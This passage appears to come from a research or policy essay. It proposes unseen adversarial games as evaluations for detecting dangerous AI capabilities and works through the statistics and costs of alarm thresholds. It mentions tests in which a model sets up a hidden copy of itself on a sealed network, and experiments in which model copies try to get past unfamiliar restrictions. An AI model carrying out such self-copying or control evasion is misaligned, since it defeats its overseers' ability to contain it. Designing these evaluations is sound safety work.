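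Tests of real work are becoming less useful for finding what models can't do. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on its abilities. METR still judged the model unlikely to be able to automate research projects lasting several weeks. It based this on all the available evidence, including trends from earlier models, some information from Anthropic, and the model's mistakes, such as focusing on the wrong measures of success. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic's best task-based tests of research ability had also saturated.

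Assessors therefore need new tests that the best models still fail. Unseen games could be some of these tests if they were much harder and longer than ARC-AGI-3. To be relevant to covert capabilities, the games would also need opponents who adapt to what the player does.

### What would justify a game-based threshold

To act on a game score, a regulator would first need evidence that high scores tend to come before something dangerous. Researchers could test many models from several developers on secret games, using the strongest general-purpose harnesses available. They would then check whether each developer's next model passed a separate test of dangerous work, such as setting up a hidden copy of itself on a sealed network. They would have to fix the threshold before seeing the results.

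Suppose researchers tested 30 models on unseen games, and ten of them were followed by a model that passed the dangerous test. If a score threshold on the games flagged nine of those ten and four of the other 20, its detection rate would be 90%, but with only ten cases the 95% confidence interval would run from about 55% to nearly 100%. The true uncertainty would be greater, because successive models from one company have much in common. The threshold would also have to outperform a general index of capability, and its warnings would have to come early enough for developers to add safeguards.

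The training experiment proposed earlier, with one copy of an open model trained on games and another on unrelated material, could test more directly whether game skill makes a system harder to control. Researchers would put both copies in a sealed network with unfamiliar restrictions and tell them to get past these, so that the test measures ability rather than whether the copies would choose to try. If the copy trained on games did better, game skill would be one cause of the ability to get around controls, as well as a sign of general progress.

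The amount of evidence needed also depends on the response to an alarm. Suppose that missing a dangerous model would cost $1 billion, and that further tests would cost $1 million and reliably identify it. The tests would be worthwhile if more than one alarm in 1,000 was correct. If the response was instead a pause in development that cost $100 million, more than one alarm in ten would have to be correct. A game score could therefore be enough to justify further tests but not a pause.
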